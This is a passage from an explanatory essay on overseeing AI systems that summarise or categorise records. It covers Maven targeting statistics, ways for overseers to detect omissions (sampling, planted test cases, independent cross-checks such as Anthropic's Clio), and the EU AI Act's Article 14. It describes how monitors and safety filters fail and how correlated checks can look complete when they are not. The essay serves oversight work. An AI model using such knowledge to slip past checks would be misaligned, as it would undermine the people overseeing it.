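| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, but President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures therefore can't establish that Maven caused the rise. They are also weak evidence about Palantir's new proposal, because software that recognises objects in images is quite different from a database of schools.

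Adding civilians to the schema could also make commanders less careful. If the screen shows an estimate of four civilian deaths and the rules permit five, a commander may treat the estimate as permission and stop asking how it was calculated. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether this was happening because, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes, few people outside the government and its contractors are familiar with how the current platform works.

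### Checks that an overseer could run

The simplest check is to read some of the original records. In Allegheny County, staff who could open a family's full history were able to make up for wrong scores. An official who reads a random sample of notes each month could similarly notice what the summaries leave out. The cost depends on how rare the missing thing is:

| Share of records that contain the missing thing | Records to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | Time at five minutes each |
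|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |

An official who sees one example may also fail to recognise the pattern. Reading records intrudes on people's privacy too, which is one reason Anthropic built Clio, and some records are distressing to read. A few hours of reading a month still seems a cheap way to find common omissions, compared with the salaries of the people who rely on the summaries, but the official needs a better way to choose what to read in order to find rare ones.

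One way is to start with the residual category, which the journalists in Plainfield could understand only by reading individual reports. An agency could have a model group everything under "other" each quarter and have a person read a few records from each group. This is inexpensive because it covers only part of the data, but it will miss cases that staff forced into a named category, as Danish officers may do when they report a stolen excavator as a stolen vehicle. In a system like Clio, the groups discarded for being too small are the nearest thing to "other", so an overseer should ask what share of the records went into them.

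Overseers can also plant cases by writing fictional reports that fit no category, putting them in a test copy of the system, and checking whether they reach the official's briefing. The test copy is important because a caseworker who found a fictional report in the live system might send an investigator to a real address. If none of 20 planted reports reaches the briefing, the true share of such reports that would get through is probably below 14%. Researchers used a similar method in the cockpit and mammogram experiments, where they deliberately made the machine fail, but no study described here has planted cases to test the categories of a working institution. The main difficulty is that people can plant only cases they can imagine, so it would help to get ideas from outsiders, such as the families, patients or suspects whom the records describe.

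The most demanding check is to build a second set of categories independently and compare the results. Anthropic did something like this with Clio. A model scored how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the average score for each Clio group with how often the company's existing safety filters had flagged conversations in that group. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The disagreements were useful because they revealed errors in the filters, which had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and *Dungeons & Dragons* players discussing how much damage a monster could do. The filters had also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

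When two teams search the same records, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 problems, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the problems the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the problems, which puts the total at about 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about 10 remain.

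This estimate assumes that the teams are independent. If both use the same language model, they will tend to find the same problems and miss the same ones. With 28 problems on both lists, the estimated total would be about 43, of which the teams have found 42. The search would look almost complete even though both teams had missed the same problems. The comparison at Anthropic has some of this weakness, since one company built both measures and the researchers treated the model's scores as correct. A second system also costs much more than an afternoon of reading, so it makes most sense where a miss could kill someone. None of these checks can find facts that nobody recorded. To find those, an agency has to ask people outside its own files, as surveys of crime victims do.

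### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include some systems used in policing, migration, public benefits and emergency healthcare. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names and describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. A separate article requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to competent people.

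Under the original Act, these rules would apply to the uses it lists from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, a benefits office that introduces an AI advisor in late 2026 would have about a year before the rules apply.

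The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so targeting software and most intelligence analysis fall outside it. It also exempts systems that only prepare material for somebody else's assessment, unless they profile people. A supplier might argue that a model which summarises case files qualifies for this exemption, even though the summary may determine what the official hears about.

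Awareness is also a weak remedy for missing categories, since teaching people about automation bias did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's second cockpit experiment. The duty to understand a system's limitations could be more useful if regulators read it as requiring suppliers to tell officials which kinds of fact the system cannot store or will not report.
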